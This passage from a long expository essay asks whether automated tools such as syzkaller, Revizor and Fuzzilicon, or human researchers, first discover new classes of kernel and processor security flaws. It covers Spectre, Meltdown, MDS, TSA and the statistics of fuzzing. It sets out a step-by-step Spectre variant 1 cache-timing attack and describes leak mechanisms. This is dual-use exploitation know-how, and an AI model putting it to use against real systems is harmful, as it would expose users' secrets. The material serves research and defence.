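| Another improvement to syzkaller | 10.5% |
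| A new or improved sanitizer | 0.3% |

The repairs in the fourth row matter because a kernel that crashes early in a program never reaches the code after that point. Changes in the second row could be almost accidental. For example, a joystick driver kept using memory that the kernel had released, but the faulty pointer usually pointed to valid memory. After a developer changed how an unrelated file system compressed small files, the pointer sometimes pointed outside valid memory, where KASAN could detect the error.

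Sanitizers helped to detect 42% of the bugs, but the study credits a sanitizer only if a change to it made the bug findable. Their tiny share therefore need not contradict the KCSAN result. KASAN joined the kernel in 2015, two years before syzbot started, so its arrival could not count. syzbot used KMSAN only on a side branch of the kernel until late in the period, and the study covered only the main branch. When Bursey and colleagues separately examined eight bugs that KMSAN had found around the time it joined the kernel, they traced four to the commit that added it.

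The sample leaves out many difficult bugs. The researchers collected 1,407 and dropped about half, many of them races they could not quickly reproduce. The sample also contains only bugs that syzbot eventually found. As an outside check, the researchers looked at 30 recent kernel CVEs and concluded that syzbot could not have found 13 of them. The first version of the study attributed seven of those to missing descriptions. In one case, CVE-2022-29156, syzkaller had a description of the right call but lacked one flag needed to reach the faulty module.

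### Errors that no sanitizer reports

Some errors produce no symptom that syzbot can detect. Suppose a programmer forgets to check whether a user is allowed to read a file. The kernel opens the file, copies valid data into valid memory and returns normally. There is no crash, uninitialised value or race, so syzbot records a successful call. The kernel flaw Copy Fail was also a silent logic error.

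Zalewski could catch a comparable problem in bash because importing a function should never create a file or start another program. A kernel routinely does both at users' request. To tell whether it should have done so in a particular case, an oracle would need someone to write machine-checkable rules about who may do what.

Kernel developers do this in small pieces, such as the USB warning. Elver also describes a family of checks for concurrency mistakes that are not data races. With one, a developer can state that no other thread should write to a variable at a given point, and KCSAN reports any thread that does. The idea came from early discussions with kernel developers, who pointed out that detecting data races was not enough for the kernel's more complicated designs.

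In 2024 Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues wrote that "to find more bugs, syzbot needs some human aid". They asked kernel developers for more descriptions, more assertions in the code, and fixes for open bugs that were stopping the fuzzer from getting further.

### How the kernel differs from Shellshock

Long before syzkaller existed, people had recognised the kinds of bug it finds, and no single discovery set off the search for them in the kernel. Buffer overflows had been notorious since the Morris worm spread through one in 1988, and KCSAN builds on DataCollider, a data-race detector for kernels described in 2010. People also wrote the sanitizers and assertions that serve as syzkaller's oracle, and the descriptions that limit where it searches. Within those limits, syzkaller uses coverage feedback to steer the search and finds the individual bugs. The sanitizers' reports therefore include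 no counterexample, weak or strong, to the pattern in which people discover a kind of failure and automated tools find its variants.

The bash bugs were found in a short search that followed one insight about one entry point, whereas people have added knowledge to kernel fuzzing gradually for a decade, and the search has never stopped. Kernel fuzzing is much better evidence than Shellshock that machines find known kinds of flaw in large numbers. It is weaker evidence that people have to identify a kind of flaw first, because a sanitizer can report only the errors its developers defined, which builds that order into the method.

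syzbot's rules for crashes and hangs are more general and could catch a kind of failure that nobody has described. But syzkaller labels crashes by matching text in the console output, and while a bug is open, syzbot's documentation explains, the service merges similar-looking crashes into it. If a kernel hung for an entirely new reason, a developer would have to notice that in a report that might look much like the others.

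## After Spectre, did people or tools find the new variants?

The search for processor flaws after Spectre is a better test of the overall pattern than kernel fuzzing, because researchers gave some of the later tools much less guidance. In 2018, researchers had to give their search tool an attack pattern. By 2022, another tool needed only a description of what a processor is allowed to leak.

### How a processor leaks data by guessing

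A processor can execute hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. Instead of waiting, it predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor throws away the results and continues from the right place. But the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data in 64-byte blocks called lines.

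Suppose a program contains this code, and an outsider chooses `x`:

`if (x < size) y = table[array[x] * 64];`

If `array` has 16 one-byte entries, the check should stop anyone from reading beyond them. An attacker who can also read `table` gets round the check as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code many times with values of `x` below 16, so the processor learns to predict that the check will succeed.
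2. The attacker clears `table` and `size` from the cache and runs the code with `x` set to 1000. That location is far outside the array and holds a secret byte, say 75.
3. The processor has to fetch `size` from main memory before it can do the check. Meanwhile it predicts success, reads the 75, and then reads `table[75 * 64]`, which brings line 75 of `table` into the cache.
4. When `size` arrives, the processor finds that 1000 is not below 16 and discards what it read. Line 75 stays in the cache.
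5. The attacker times a read from each of the table's 256 lines. Line 75 responds fastest, so the secret byte is 75.

This is the first variant of Spectre, and it depends on finding suitable code in the victim's program. In Meltdown, the attacker's own program tries to read the kernel's memory, which the processor forbids. But before acting on the failed permission check, many Intel processors passed the forbidden value to the next few instructions, which could leave the same kind of trace in the cache.

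### The first flaws and early variants

Several people found these flaws independently in 2017. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero found both, and reported the first of them to Intel, AMD and Arm in June. The cryptographer Paul Kocher found Spectre, and teams at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus Technology each found Meltdown. In July, while the flaws were still secret, the researcher Anders Fogh published a blog post about trying to read kernel memory in this way and failing. Attacks that used cache timing were more than a decade old by then, which may be why so many people found the flaws at about the same time. None of these researchers credits an automated search in their published accounts.

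Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, count as new classes under the rule used here. Testers knew from earlier research on cache timing to look at the memory a program used, but that research gave them no reason to look for traces of work the processor had thrown away.

People also found many of the early variants by hand. Horn and Ken Johnson of Microsoft independently found Spectre variant 4, in which the processor reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has finished and so briefly uses the old value. Two academic teams found Foreshadow, a relative of Meltdown that reads data from the cache when the processor's records mark that memory as absent. In late 2018 Claudio Canella and colleagues classified the known attacks, looked for branches of the classification that nobody had tried, and found six more attacks.

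Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) attacks became public in May 2019. They exploit the fact that a read that the processor cannot complete normally may briefly receive leftover data from one of its internal buffers. Again, several groups found the leaks independently. When researchers from Michigan, Adelaide and the Australian research organisation Data61 reported one of them in January 2019, Intel replied that it already knew about it.

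### Tools that started from known attacks

CheckMate, which Caroline Trippel, Daniel Lustig and Margaret Martonosi presented in 2018, needed the most human input. A person had to supply a model of the order in which a processor's parts handle each instruction, and an exploit pattern describing the events that let an attacker learn something. One pattern was Prime+Probe, in which the attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then checks which of that data is gone. CheckMate then searched for short programs that would produce the pattern on the modelled processor.

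With that pattern, CheckMate produced SpectrePrime and MeltdownPrime, which use two processor cores. Before one core writes to a cache line, it sends the other cores a message to discard their copies, and it may do this even for a speculative write that is later cancelled. An attacker on the second core can then detect that its copy is gone. The researchers confirmed that SpectrePrime worked on a real Intel processor. Nobody had instructed CheckMate to use messages between cores, so it did more than rearrange known code. But people had already recognised speculative leaks and supplied the pattern for detecting them, so both attacks were variants.

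Transynther, which Daniel Moghimi and colleagues published in 2020, mutated the short instruction sequences central to known Meltdown-type attacks and ran the results on real chips to see what leaked. It needed no model of the processor. It found forms of MDS that affected only particular memory operations, such as fast copying of long strings. The researchers developed one of these into an attack named Medusa and used it to recover RSA keys. Medusa was a close relative of the known attacks, which is the kind of variant a search that starts from them is likely to find.

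### Revizor's test

In *Revizor*, Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2022) class both tools among those that look for known types of speculative leak. Their own tool starts from a contract, which specifies what a processor may leak. The contract lists the operations that may reveal something to an attacker, such as a memory access, which may reveal its address. It also lists the operations that the processor may get wrong while speculating, such as predicting a branch. Anything else an attacker can learn violates the contract.

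The test uses two kinds of record. A contract trace lists everything that the contract allows an attacker to learn from one run of a program, and Revizor calculates it with a modified software emulator. A hardware trace is what an attacker can actually observe on the chip, usually which parts of the cache the program touched. For a program P, two inputs A and B, and a starting state S of the processor's caches and predictors, the rule is:

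**If Contract(P, A) = Contract(P, B), then Hardware(P, A, S) = Hardware(P, B, S).**

If an attacker can't tell two inputs apart under the contract, the attacker must not be able to tell them apart on the hardware either. Revizor compares contract traces only with each other, and hardware traces only with each other, so it needs no model of the processor's internal design, which manufacturers keep secret.

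A simplified version of the researchers' example has two lines of code:

`z = array1[x]`
`if (y < 10) z = array2[y]`

Let `array1` start at address 1000 and `array2` at address 2000, with one byte per entry. Input A is x = 10, y = 20, and input B is x = 10, y = 200. Neither value of `y` is below 10, so the second read should never happen. But if the processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, it reads from `array2` anyway.

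| Trace | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that allows no speculative leaks | 1010 | 1010 |
| Hardware | 1010, 2020 | 1010, 2200 |
| Contract that allows leaks after a mispredicted branch | 1010, 2020 | 1010, 2200 |

Under the first contract, the two inputs have equal contract traces but different hardware traces, so the processor violates the contract. An attacker could learn secret information about `y`. Under the second contract, the contract traces differ, so the hardware traces may differ too without violating the contract. This example is the first variant of Spectre, though neither contract describes an attack.

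Revizor generates its programs and inputs at random. It limits the variety of the inputs, because two inputs are useful only if their contract traces match. It can't use coverage feedback, since a commercial processor doesn't expose which circuits an instruction has used. Instead it counts combinations of neighbouring instructions that are likely to trigger speculation. It starts with programs of about eight instructions and moves to longer ones after covering the simple combinations.

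Measurements on a real chip are noisy, so Revizor repeats each one 50 times and ignores traces that appear only once. A difference can also come from the processor's state instead of the inputs. For example, earlier runs may have trained the branch predictor differently for A than for B. To rule this out, Revizor swaps the two inputs' positions in the test sequence and drops the violation if the difference stays with the position. If the violation survives, the tool removes instructions one at a time until it has a minimal program. A person then has to work out why that program leaks.

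### Rediscoveries and new leaks

The researchers first tested an Intel Skylake processor against a contract that allowed no speculative leaks, and Revizor produced a case of Spectre variant 1 within minutes. They then allowed leaks from mispredicted branches and switched off the patch for variant 4, and Revizor found variant 4. After they allowed variant 4 leaks as well, it found a new, minor variant. Some instructions, such as division, take longer for some values than for others, and the delay could determine whether a speculative memory access happened before the processor cancelled it. With other settings, Revizor found MDS and a related attack. It took under two hours on average to find each known flaw on an ordinary desktop computer.

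Revizor might not have found Spectre before people did, even if somebody had built it in 2016. Its contracts described no attack, but the researchers had learned from Spectre to separate speculative from normal execution, watch the cache, and generate programs full of branches and dependent memory accesses. They also had to identify each leak before they could loosen the contract and search for the next one.

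The later finds are better evidence because nobody knew of them beforehand. Microsoft's *Revizor*, the tool's project page, lists three that matter here:

- **String comparison overrun:** On Intel and AMD processors, instructions that compare or scan strings can speculatively continue past the end of the string, which exposes the memory beyond it.
- **Zero dividend injection:** Intel processors can speculatively ignore the upper bits of a number in a 64-bit division and briefly produce a wrong result. This could matter for cryptographic code that uses division to calculate remainders.
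- **Divider state sampling:** A division by zero can briefly return a value that depends on an earlier division, even if a more privileged program did that division.

The first is close to Spectre variant 1, from which testers already knew to look for speculative reads beyond a boundary. The second is harder to classify, because the processor seems to be guessing part of a number rather than the path of a program. It is arguably more novel than the other two, though the idea that a processor might compute speculatively with wrong data was not new.

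Hofmann, Vannacci and colleagues found divider state sampling while studying what processors do after several kinds of error. It was one of three new leaks they reported in *Speculation at Fault*. MDS had already shown that an instruction that causes an error could return leftover data. Divider state sampling was a new instance of that mechanism in a different part of the chip.

Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center later found a related leak in the floating-point divider, according to Xen's *x86* (2026), a security advisory from a project that makes software for running virtual machines. The researchers described the leak in a paper about their detection tool, TREVEX. AMD rated the leak's severity at only 2 out of 10, partly because privileged code seldom uses floating-point numbers.

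### The leaks that became TSA

The strongest candidate for a class that a tool found first is a pair of leaks in AMD processors, which AMD named Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA). *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from Microsoft, ETH Zurich and elsewhere found them by extending Revizor to test the boundaries between programs that should not be able to read each other's data, such as the kernel and a user's program, or two virtual machines.

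For each boundary, a person wrote a template that fixed the order of events. Microsoft's *Tutorial* explains the template for leaks from the kernel to a user's program:

1. The user's program, playing the attacker, clears certain lines from the cache.
2. The kernel runs random instructions on secret data.
3. The user's program runs random instructions of its own.
4. The user's program checks which of the lines are back in the cache.

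The contract let the attacker learn where the kernel's code read and wrote and which path it took, but not the values it handled. People also chose the processor settings, each of which recreated conditions where at least one known leak could occur, such as a user's program trying to read kernel memory, as in Meltdown. The design therefore drew on older attacks but was not tailored to TSA, which nobody knew about.

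Switching between the kernel and a program adds a lot of noise, so one differing pair of traces proves little. The new version compares how often each trace appears, starting with 15 runs per input and going up to 320 if there seems to be a difference. In a violation that Microsoft shows, two inputs had the same contract traces, but the program touched a particular extra cache line in 287 of 318 runs with one input and 36 of 320 with the other. Finding this leak typically takes about five hours on Microsoft's test machine.

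The whole study covered three Intel and three AMD processors and took 88 machine-days. It ran almost 30 million programs and produced just two false alarms. It also detected every known leak that the researchers expected to see, along with four new ones:

| Identifier | What an attacker could learn | Where the tool found it | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-36357 | Memory that another virtual machine had recently used | AMD Zen 4 | 5.6 |
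| CVE-2024-36350 | Values that the kernel had recently written | AMD Zen 4 | 5.6 |
| CVE-2024-36349 | A register that usually holds the processor's ID | AMD Zen 1, all three Intel chips | 3.8 |
| CVE-2024-36348 | Some of the processor's configuration settings | AMD Zen 2 and Zen 4 | 3.8 |

The last two are variants of a known type of leak from privileged registers. AMD had said its processors were immune to this type, and Intel had already documented the first of the two on its own chips.

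The first two leaks became known as TSA. Oleksenko and colleagues showed that they were real and described instructions that triggered them, but when they wrote the paper they did not know the root cause of the leak between virtual machines. They warned that there might be simpler ways to exploit it.

### What AMD's engineers worked out

The researchers reported the leaks in June 2024, and AMD published its explanation in July 2025. According to AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), both leaks come from an event called false completion. The processor predicts that a read from memory will finish quickly, so it schedules the instructions that depend on the result, but the read fails to finish. By the time the processor detects this, the dependent instructions may have received leftover data. The processor then repeats the read and reruns those instructions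 with the right value.

AMD identified two sources of the leftover data. In TSA-L1, it comes from the L1 cache, the one closest to the processor's core. To save time, the processor looks up data there by a microtag, a short code calculated from the address. Two addresses can share a microtag, so the processor may pick up data from a different address. In TSA-SQ, the data comes from the store queue, which holds values on their way to memory. A read may match a write whose value isn't ready yet and pick up an older value left in the same place in the queue.

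Reads and writes that depend on the leftover value don't fetch anything until the right value arrives, so the leftover value can't leave the kind of cache trace that Spectre uses, such as line 75. But it can affect how long other instructions take.

Revizor monitored only the cache, but it caught the leak because the Meltdown setting happened to turn differences in timing into differences in the cache. When the user's program makes a forbidden access, the processor soon cancels the instructions that follow it. If a slow instruction finishes before the cancellation, a later memory access has time to leave a mark in the cache; otherwise, it doesn't. Microsoft's researchers later found that the forbidden access wasn't strictly necessary for TSA-SQ, though it helped create the right conditions.

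Press reports disagreed about who discovered TSA. TechSpot's *AMD warns of new Meltdown, Spectre-style flaws in desktop and server CPUs* reports that AMD discovered it while investigating Microsoft's report. The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), citing AMD, attributes the discovery to the Microsoft and ETH Zurich study. By the four attribution questions, the tool produced the first instances, the researchers chose where to search and supplied the oracle, and AMD's engineers recognised the class, because they stated the mechanism that the two leaks shared.

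### Is TSA a new class?

AMD calls TSA "a new class of speculative side channels", a label it doesn't give every report. In August 2026 it described another timing leak, involving repeated string instructions, as a variant of known techniques. But a manufacturer's label doesn't settle whether TSA is new. That depends on whether earlier published descriptions would have led a competent tester to look for it.

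There is a reasonable case that people would have found TSA on their own. The MDS attacks had shown that reads could pick up leftover data from internal buffers, including one that holds pending writes. In 2020 researchers had worked out how AMD calculates its microtags and used matching tags to learn which addresses a victim was accessing. In 2022 Revizor had found that a race between instructions could turn a timing difference into a trace in the cache. Someone who combined these results might have suspected something like TSA.

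The case against is stronger, because the instructions in the earlier descriptions were wrong for TSA. A tester following the published method for MDS would have used the leaked value to select a cache line and then looked for that line, which never appears with TSA. The earlier methods also focused on reads that caused an error or needed special handling, but a false completion can happen during an ordinary read that the processor silently repeats. No single earlier description identified this mechanism or included a definite way to find it.

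TSA is therefore probably a new class, though a narrow one. This would make it a weak counterexample to the pattern, because a tool found the first instances before people recognised the class. It is one of the better weak counterexamples because the oracle was general. The contract required only that the kernel's secrets not affect what a user's program could measure, and didn't mention false completions, store queues or instruction timing.

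The answer depends on how broadly one defines the class. If it includes every case where a processor briefly passes leftover data to the wrong instruction, TSA is one more variant of a mechanism that people described in 2019. The tool also relied on people, who had based every test setting on a known leak.

### The search after TSA

AMD's explanation gave others a mechanism to look for, but AMD's first list of affected processors was incomplete. In July 2025 AMD said that only its Family 19h chips were vulnerable, which Xen's *advisory 471* identified as the Zen 3 and Zen 4 designs. AMD cleared most of the Zen 5 family. It reversed this in November 2026, as The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reported. Zen 5 had forms of both original leaks and a third, CVE-2026-0004, which may expose data in the L1 cache. Xen's developers call it TSA-Fill.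 AMD's first analysis was wrong even though its engineers knew the mechanism and had the chip designs. The original study had tested Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 4 but not Zen 5.

Skyfall, an attack by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, appeared the same week. Ordinary programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses that identify actual locations in memory. *SKYFALL* reports that AMD processors calculate microtags from both kinds of address. An attacker who controls the host computer can choose a virtual address whose microtag matches that of a protected physical address, and then use TSA to read the data there.

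The team combined this with gaps in AMD's fixes. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), a host can deliberately make a protected virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor has copied part of the machine's saved state into the cache, and it doesn't clear the data as it usually would. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, but they had altered its kernel to pause at the right moment.

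Skyfall reverses the usual roles. A tool found the first instances of TSA, and people who had studied the mechanism then extended it to data the original tests had not covered.

### Fuzzilicon and flaws in microcode

Processors carry out their more complicated instructions with microcode, small built-in programs that manufacturers can patch. Researchers had already found by hand that microcode could leak data through speculation, and named this class of flaw µSpectre. *Fuzzilicon* (Lenzen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes a fuzzer built to look for flaws in microcode.

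Unlike Revizor, Fuzzilicon has coverage feedback from inside the processor. The researchers used an engineering mode that Intel normally keeps locked, and used the mechanism for patching microcode to count how often each part of the microcode ran. They did this on one low-cost chip from Intel's Goldmont family and reached about 16% of the microcode locations they could monitor.

Fuzzilicon also has a general oracle, adapted from the fuzzing method used to find Zenbleed, a 2023 flaw in AMD processors. The oracle runs each program twice, once unchanged and once with added instructions that make the processor finish each step before starting the next. If the two runs leave different values in the registers, speculation or reordering may have changed the program's result.

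The fuzzer rediscovered µSpectre and found two previously unknown speculative flaws in microcode. Lenzen and colleagues already knew about µSpectre and had set up part of their system specifically to look for speculation in microcode, so the rediscovery was not a blind test. The two new flaws are useful finds because microcode is very hard to inspect by hand. They are also variants, since testers already knew from µSpectre what to look for and where.

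## Why do tools fill in a known class more easily than they find a new one?

Once someone has described a class of flaw, a tester knows where to look, what input to start from and what to count as a failure. Someone searching for an unknown kind of flaw has to guess all three. After Shellshock was disclosed, for example, testers knew to put text in bash's environment variables, and Zalewski could seed his fuzzer with a valid function definition and knew that a stray file or process was a sign of failure.

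### What a good seed is worth

In a talk, Böhme (2023) used a toy program to show how much the starting point matters in fuzzing. The program reads four characters, checks them one at a time, and crashes if they spell `bad!`. Each character can take 256 values, so there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. A fuzzer that generates inputs at random needs about that many tries on average to trigger the crash.

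Now suppose the tester supplies `bad?` as a seed, and the fuzzer changes one randomly chosen character to a random value. It picks the last character one time in four and the exclamation mark one time in 256, so it needs 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries on average. Böhme admitted that he had "cheated a little bit" by choosing such a good seed. But a tester who has studied one flaw of a class often has a good seed already, because the input that triggered that flaw may need only a small change to trigger another.

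With coverage feedback, the fuzzer can start from a random input and save each input that gets one more character right. The four characters take about 1,024, 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 tries, or roughly 10,000 in all. Each character takes more tries than the last because the fuzzer has one more saved input to choose from.

Böhme's machine could generate all 4.3 billion inputs in 6.3 seconds, so the method hardly matters for a four-character word. The same arithmetic for an eight-character word gives a very different picture:

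| Method | Average tries, four characters | Average tries, eight characters |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 4.3 billion | 18 billion billion |
| Random start with coverage feedback | about 10,000 | about 74,000 |
| Seed with one wrong character, changing one character at random | 1,024 | 2,048 |

At the same speed, the random search for eight characters would take about 850 years. Coverage feedback helps only because the program checks the characters one at a time. If it compared all eight at once, an input with seven right would run the same code as an input with none right, and the fuzzer would not save it, though the seed would still work.

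Knowing where to look also saves effort. With the right seed, a tester who knows which program contains the flaw needs about 1,000 tries on average to find it. If the flaw is in one of 1,000 programs and the tester doesn't know which, dividing the effort equally among them raises the average to about a million tries.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

If `bad!` made the toy program print another user's password instead of crashing, the fuzzer would reach the flaw just as quickly but record a normal run. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, found that only two of twelve testing systems that adapt to feedback had oracles designed for security, and one of those two checks for patterns taken from known classes of vulnerability. The other ten relied on signs such as crashes and new coverage, which don't reveal a bypassed login or a secret that leaks through timing.

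Sometimes nobody has thought of the property a program should have. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of Markup, an image editor that Google added to Android in 2018. When users cropped a picture, the file kept the part they had removed, and researchers didn't notice until 2023. A fuzzer looking for crashes would have missed this bug because it didn't cause one.

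Böhme's example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, shows that even a mathematical proof can leave some kinds of failure unchecked. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, and researchers had proved that it kept information confidential under a stated policy. Spectre attacks broke that guarantee by inferring secrets from small differences in running time. The proof had not required running time to be independent of secrets.

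After Spectre, people could state the missing requirement, but they still had to turn it into something a machine could check. For example, a rule could forbid speculation on branches that depend on a secret, or require that the number of cache hits and misses not depend on a secret. Böhme points out that such rules cover only some of the ways a processor's shortcuts can reveal a secret. A check written for a known class can therefore be very good at finding variants of that class and still miss a closely related class.

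### Counting bugs as species

A fuzzing run that finds nothing new might mean that little remains to be found, or that the fuzzer needs more time. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) used a method from ecology to estimate which is more likely. An ecologist who collects insects in a forest catches some species thousands of times and others only once, and wants to know how much is still missing. In fuzzing, each distinct bug can count as a species, and each input that triggers it as one insect caught. Böhme also applies the method to distinct paths through a program, which are much more common than bugs.

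The estimate comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while working on German naval codes in the Second World War. If a fuzzer has tried n inputs and has seen f₁ species exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is:

**Chance that the next input shows a new species ≈ f₁ / n**

Suppose a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs, and 20 bugs have each appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input reveals a new bug is 20 / 10,000,000 = 0.000002, or one in 500,000. At 1,000 inputs a second, the tester can expect to wait a little over eight minutes for the next new bug.

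The formula ignores species that appeared many times because the last input can show something new only if no earlier input triggered the same bug. Just 20 of the 10 million inputs triggered a bug that no other input did, so if the inputs were shuffled, the chance that one of those 20 came last would be 20 in 10 million. The next input after those 10 million should have nearly the same chance of showing something new.

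The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the formula on a simulated code book. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new key was 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

Böhme tested the method by running AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was below one in a million. AFL found no crashes in a full week. An input that triggered an undiscovered crash would also count as a new species, so the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes the program.

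### What the estimate leaves out

That ceiling applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate and failures its oracle can detect. Böhme compares the first limit to a net that doesn't catch animals smaller than its mesh. Someone could have fuzzed bash with ordinary script files until the estimate was close to zero and still missed Shellshock, because no input would have put a function definition in an environment variable.

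The oracle also limits what a tool can find. If a processor test compares only the final results of a calculation, it can't distinguish a run that leaks a secret through the cache from a harmless one. More runs can make the tester more confident that the results are correct, but they provide no evidence about the leak.

The method is also hard to apply to failure classes, because 20 bugs that each appeared once might all be buffer overflows, and the next new species might be another. To estimate the chance of a new class, a tester would have to count classes as species, and would need a way to tell that a failure belonged to a class nobody had described. People, rather than tools, have mostly done this.

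The estimate can also be wrong even when used within its proper limits. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a hypothetical program in which the hundredth run enters a rarely used section and covers about 1,000 new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen exactly once rises from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 runs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. The paper's correction counts the runs that contain a piece seen only once, rather than the pieces themselves. Three runs do, so the corrected estimate is 3%. In tests on real programs, the correction reduced the median error to a fifth of its former size.

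Another difficulty is that coverage feedback violates the formula's assumption that the chance of hitting each species stays fixed. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) explains that a fuzzer with feedback becomes more likely to hit a particular error as it builds better seeds. Researchers are still working on corrections, but none of them would extend the estimate to inputs the fuzzer can't make or failures the oracle can't detect.

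### The cost of the next bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the effort needed for each discovery rises during a search. They ran two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Most of the programs came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. A smaller set of 25 programs contained known vulnerabilities, so the researchers could measure how long the fuzzers took to find each one.

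They simulated larger numbers of machines by dividing the time one machine took. If a fuzzer found a bug after an hour on one machine, they counted it as half an hour on two. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do worse. In a small test, 32 fuzzers running side by side without sharing inputs did not gain much more from the extra machines than fuzzers with no coverage feedback did.

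Finding the same bugs faster took proportionally more machines. With 512 machines instead of one, the time to find the same vulnerabilities in the set of 25 programs fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. This mostly illustrates the proportional relationship, since the result follows almost directly from the rescaling.

For new bugs, each doubling of the number of machines added a roughly constant number of finds in the same time, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of extra bugs. If one extra bug requires twice as many machines, ten extra bugs require about 1,000 times as many. Some programs showed an even poorer return in new code covered.

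Böhme and Falk explain the result by supposing that a few bugs are easy to hit and many are extremely rare. In their simulation, each bug was about half as likely as the one before it. Once a fuzzer has found every bug it hits at least once in a million tries, it needs about two million tries to find the next one, four million for the one after that, and so on. The rule fails if only one bug is left or if all the bugs are equally likely, but neither seems typical of the programs they tested.

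Böhme and Falk compared bugs that a fuzzer had already found with bugs that it hadn't. A variant in another program is also a bug that nobody has found yet, so their study doesn't directly explain why tools find variants more easily than new classes. They also kept the fuzzer the same throughout, whereas someone who knows about a class can change the fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann, a fuzzing researcher who commented on their results, argued that better mutations and feedback could cut the resources needed to find a bug "by orders of magnitude".

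In the toy program, the seed `bad?` reduces the average number of tries from 2³² to 2¹⁰. To get the same speed-up with random inputs, a tester would need about four million (2²²) machines instead of one.

Knowing about a class also lets people test for it in parts of a program where nobody has looked for it before. Böhme and Falk conclude that a fuzzer finds most of the vulnerabilities in an untested program with relatively little effort. Old code can effectively become untested again when someone adds a new entry point or oracle. This would explain why Zalewski needed only a couple of hours to find two flaws in a 25-year-old feature, and why KCSAN reported hundreds of data races in two days.

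### Could the pattern be an artefact?

The historical record could make people look better at finding new classes than they are, because people write the reports and name the classes. If a fuzzer produces a strange crash and an engineer explains it, the engineer usually gets credit for the discovery. Asking the four attribution questions corrects some of this bias, but only if the report includes how the first instance was found. Microsoft's account of the Chakra flaw doesn't include this. The true first instance may also be in an old crash report that somebody filed under a known class.

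The timing of tool-building could have a similar effect. Böhme (2025), in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, complains that researchers "perpetually develop new techniques for every new type of vulnerability" that existing methods miss, and that they judge progress by checking whether known attacks still work. A tool built because a class has become famous cannot have discovered that class. The many variants it finds are good evidence that it works, but they don't show whether an earlier, more general tool could have found the first one.

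Failed searches by people are mostly missing from the record. Anders Fogh's 2017 post about failing to read kernel memory is a rare exception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people made 5,000 serious attempts to find new classes and succeeded ten times, while researchers ran 50 broad automated searches and one succeeded. A history of discoveries would list ten by people and only one by an automated search, even though 2% of the automated searches succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the human attempts. Failed automated searches often go unpublished too, so nobody can tell from the successes alone which method succeeds more often per attempt.

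These biases can't explain why a known class helps tools. Bursey and colleagues found that syzbot could not reach some kernel bugs without a particular description, and that result doesn't depend on who wrote the report or received the credit. The biases weaken the claim that tools rarely come first more, because it rests on a few famous discoveries.

A controlled experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would run the same tool for the same computing time on programs with flaws unknown to its builders. They would vary whether the tool received the location, the seed and the oracle for the class. If the technical explanation is right, the tool should find far fewer flaws without this help. If the pattern is mostly an artefact, a general tool should do nearly as well without it.

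Researchers could also take a general tool from before a class became known, run it on software or processors of the same age, and see whether it finds a first instance. The tool would have to be old, since a newer one may reflect what its designers learned from the discovery, as Revizor did after Spectre. Researchers could also search archives of old crash reports for instances that predate the first human description. Finding many would suggest that tools had found the first instance of a class more often than the published history shows.

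Neither test would measure how productive people are. To measure that, researchers would need to register each search before starting it and record the hours spent, the computing used and the result, even if they found nothing.

### When a tool should be able to come first

If the technical explanation is right, a tool can find the first instance of a new class when it has a general oracle and a generator broad enough to reach the flaw. The oracle must be general because nobody can write a specific check for a flaw they haven't imagined. It must also check a property that the flaw violates. The crash-or-hang rule is general, but it would not have caught the picture data that Markup left behind.

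Differential fuzzing can find some flaws that don't cause crashes. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes DIFFUZZ, which runs a program twice with the same public input but different secrets and searches for inputs that maximize the difference in resource use, such as running time. A large difference, whatever causes it, suggests that an outsider could learn something about the secret. A person still has to mark which input is secret and choose what to measure. Revizor's contract works in a similar way for processors.

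The generator has to trigger the flaw within a realistic number of tries, and a broader generator usually triggers any one flaw less often. If each input has probability p of triggering a flaw, the chance of finding it in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one input in a trillion triggers the flaw, a billion tries have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A tool is therefore more likely to find a new kind of flaw before people do where short inputs can expose serious flaws, as with Revizor's programs of about eight instructions, or where coverage feedback can guide the search towards a flaw step by step.

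## Has an automated search ever found a new class first?

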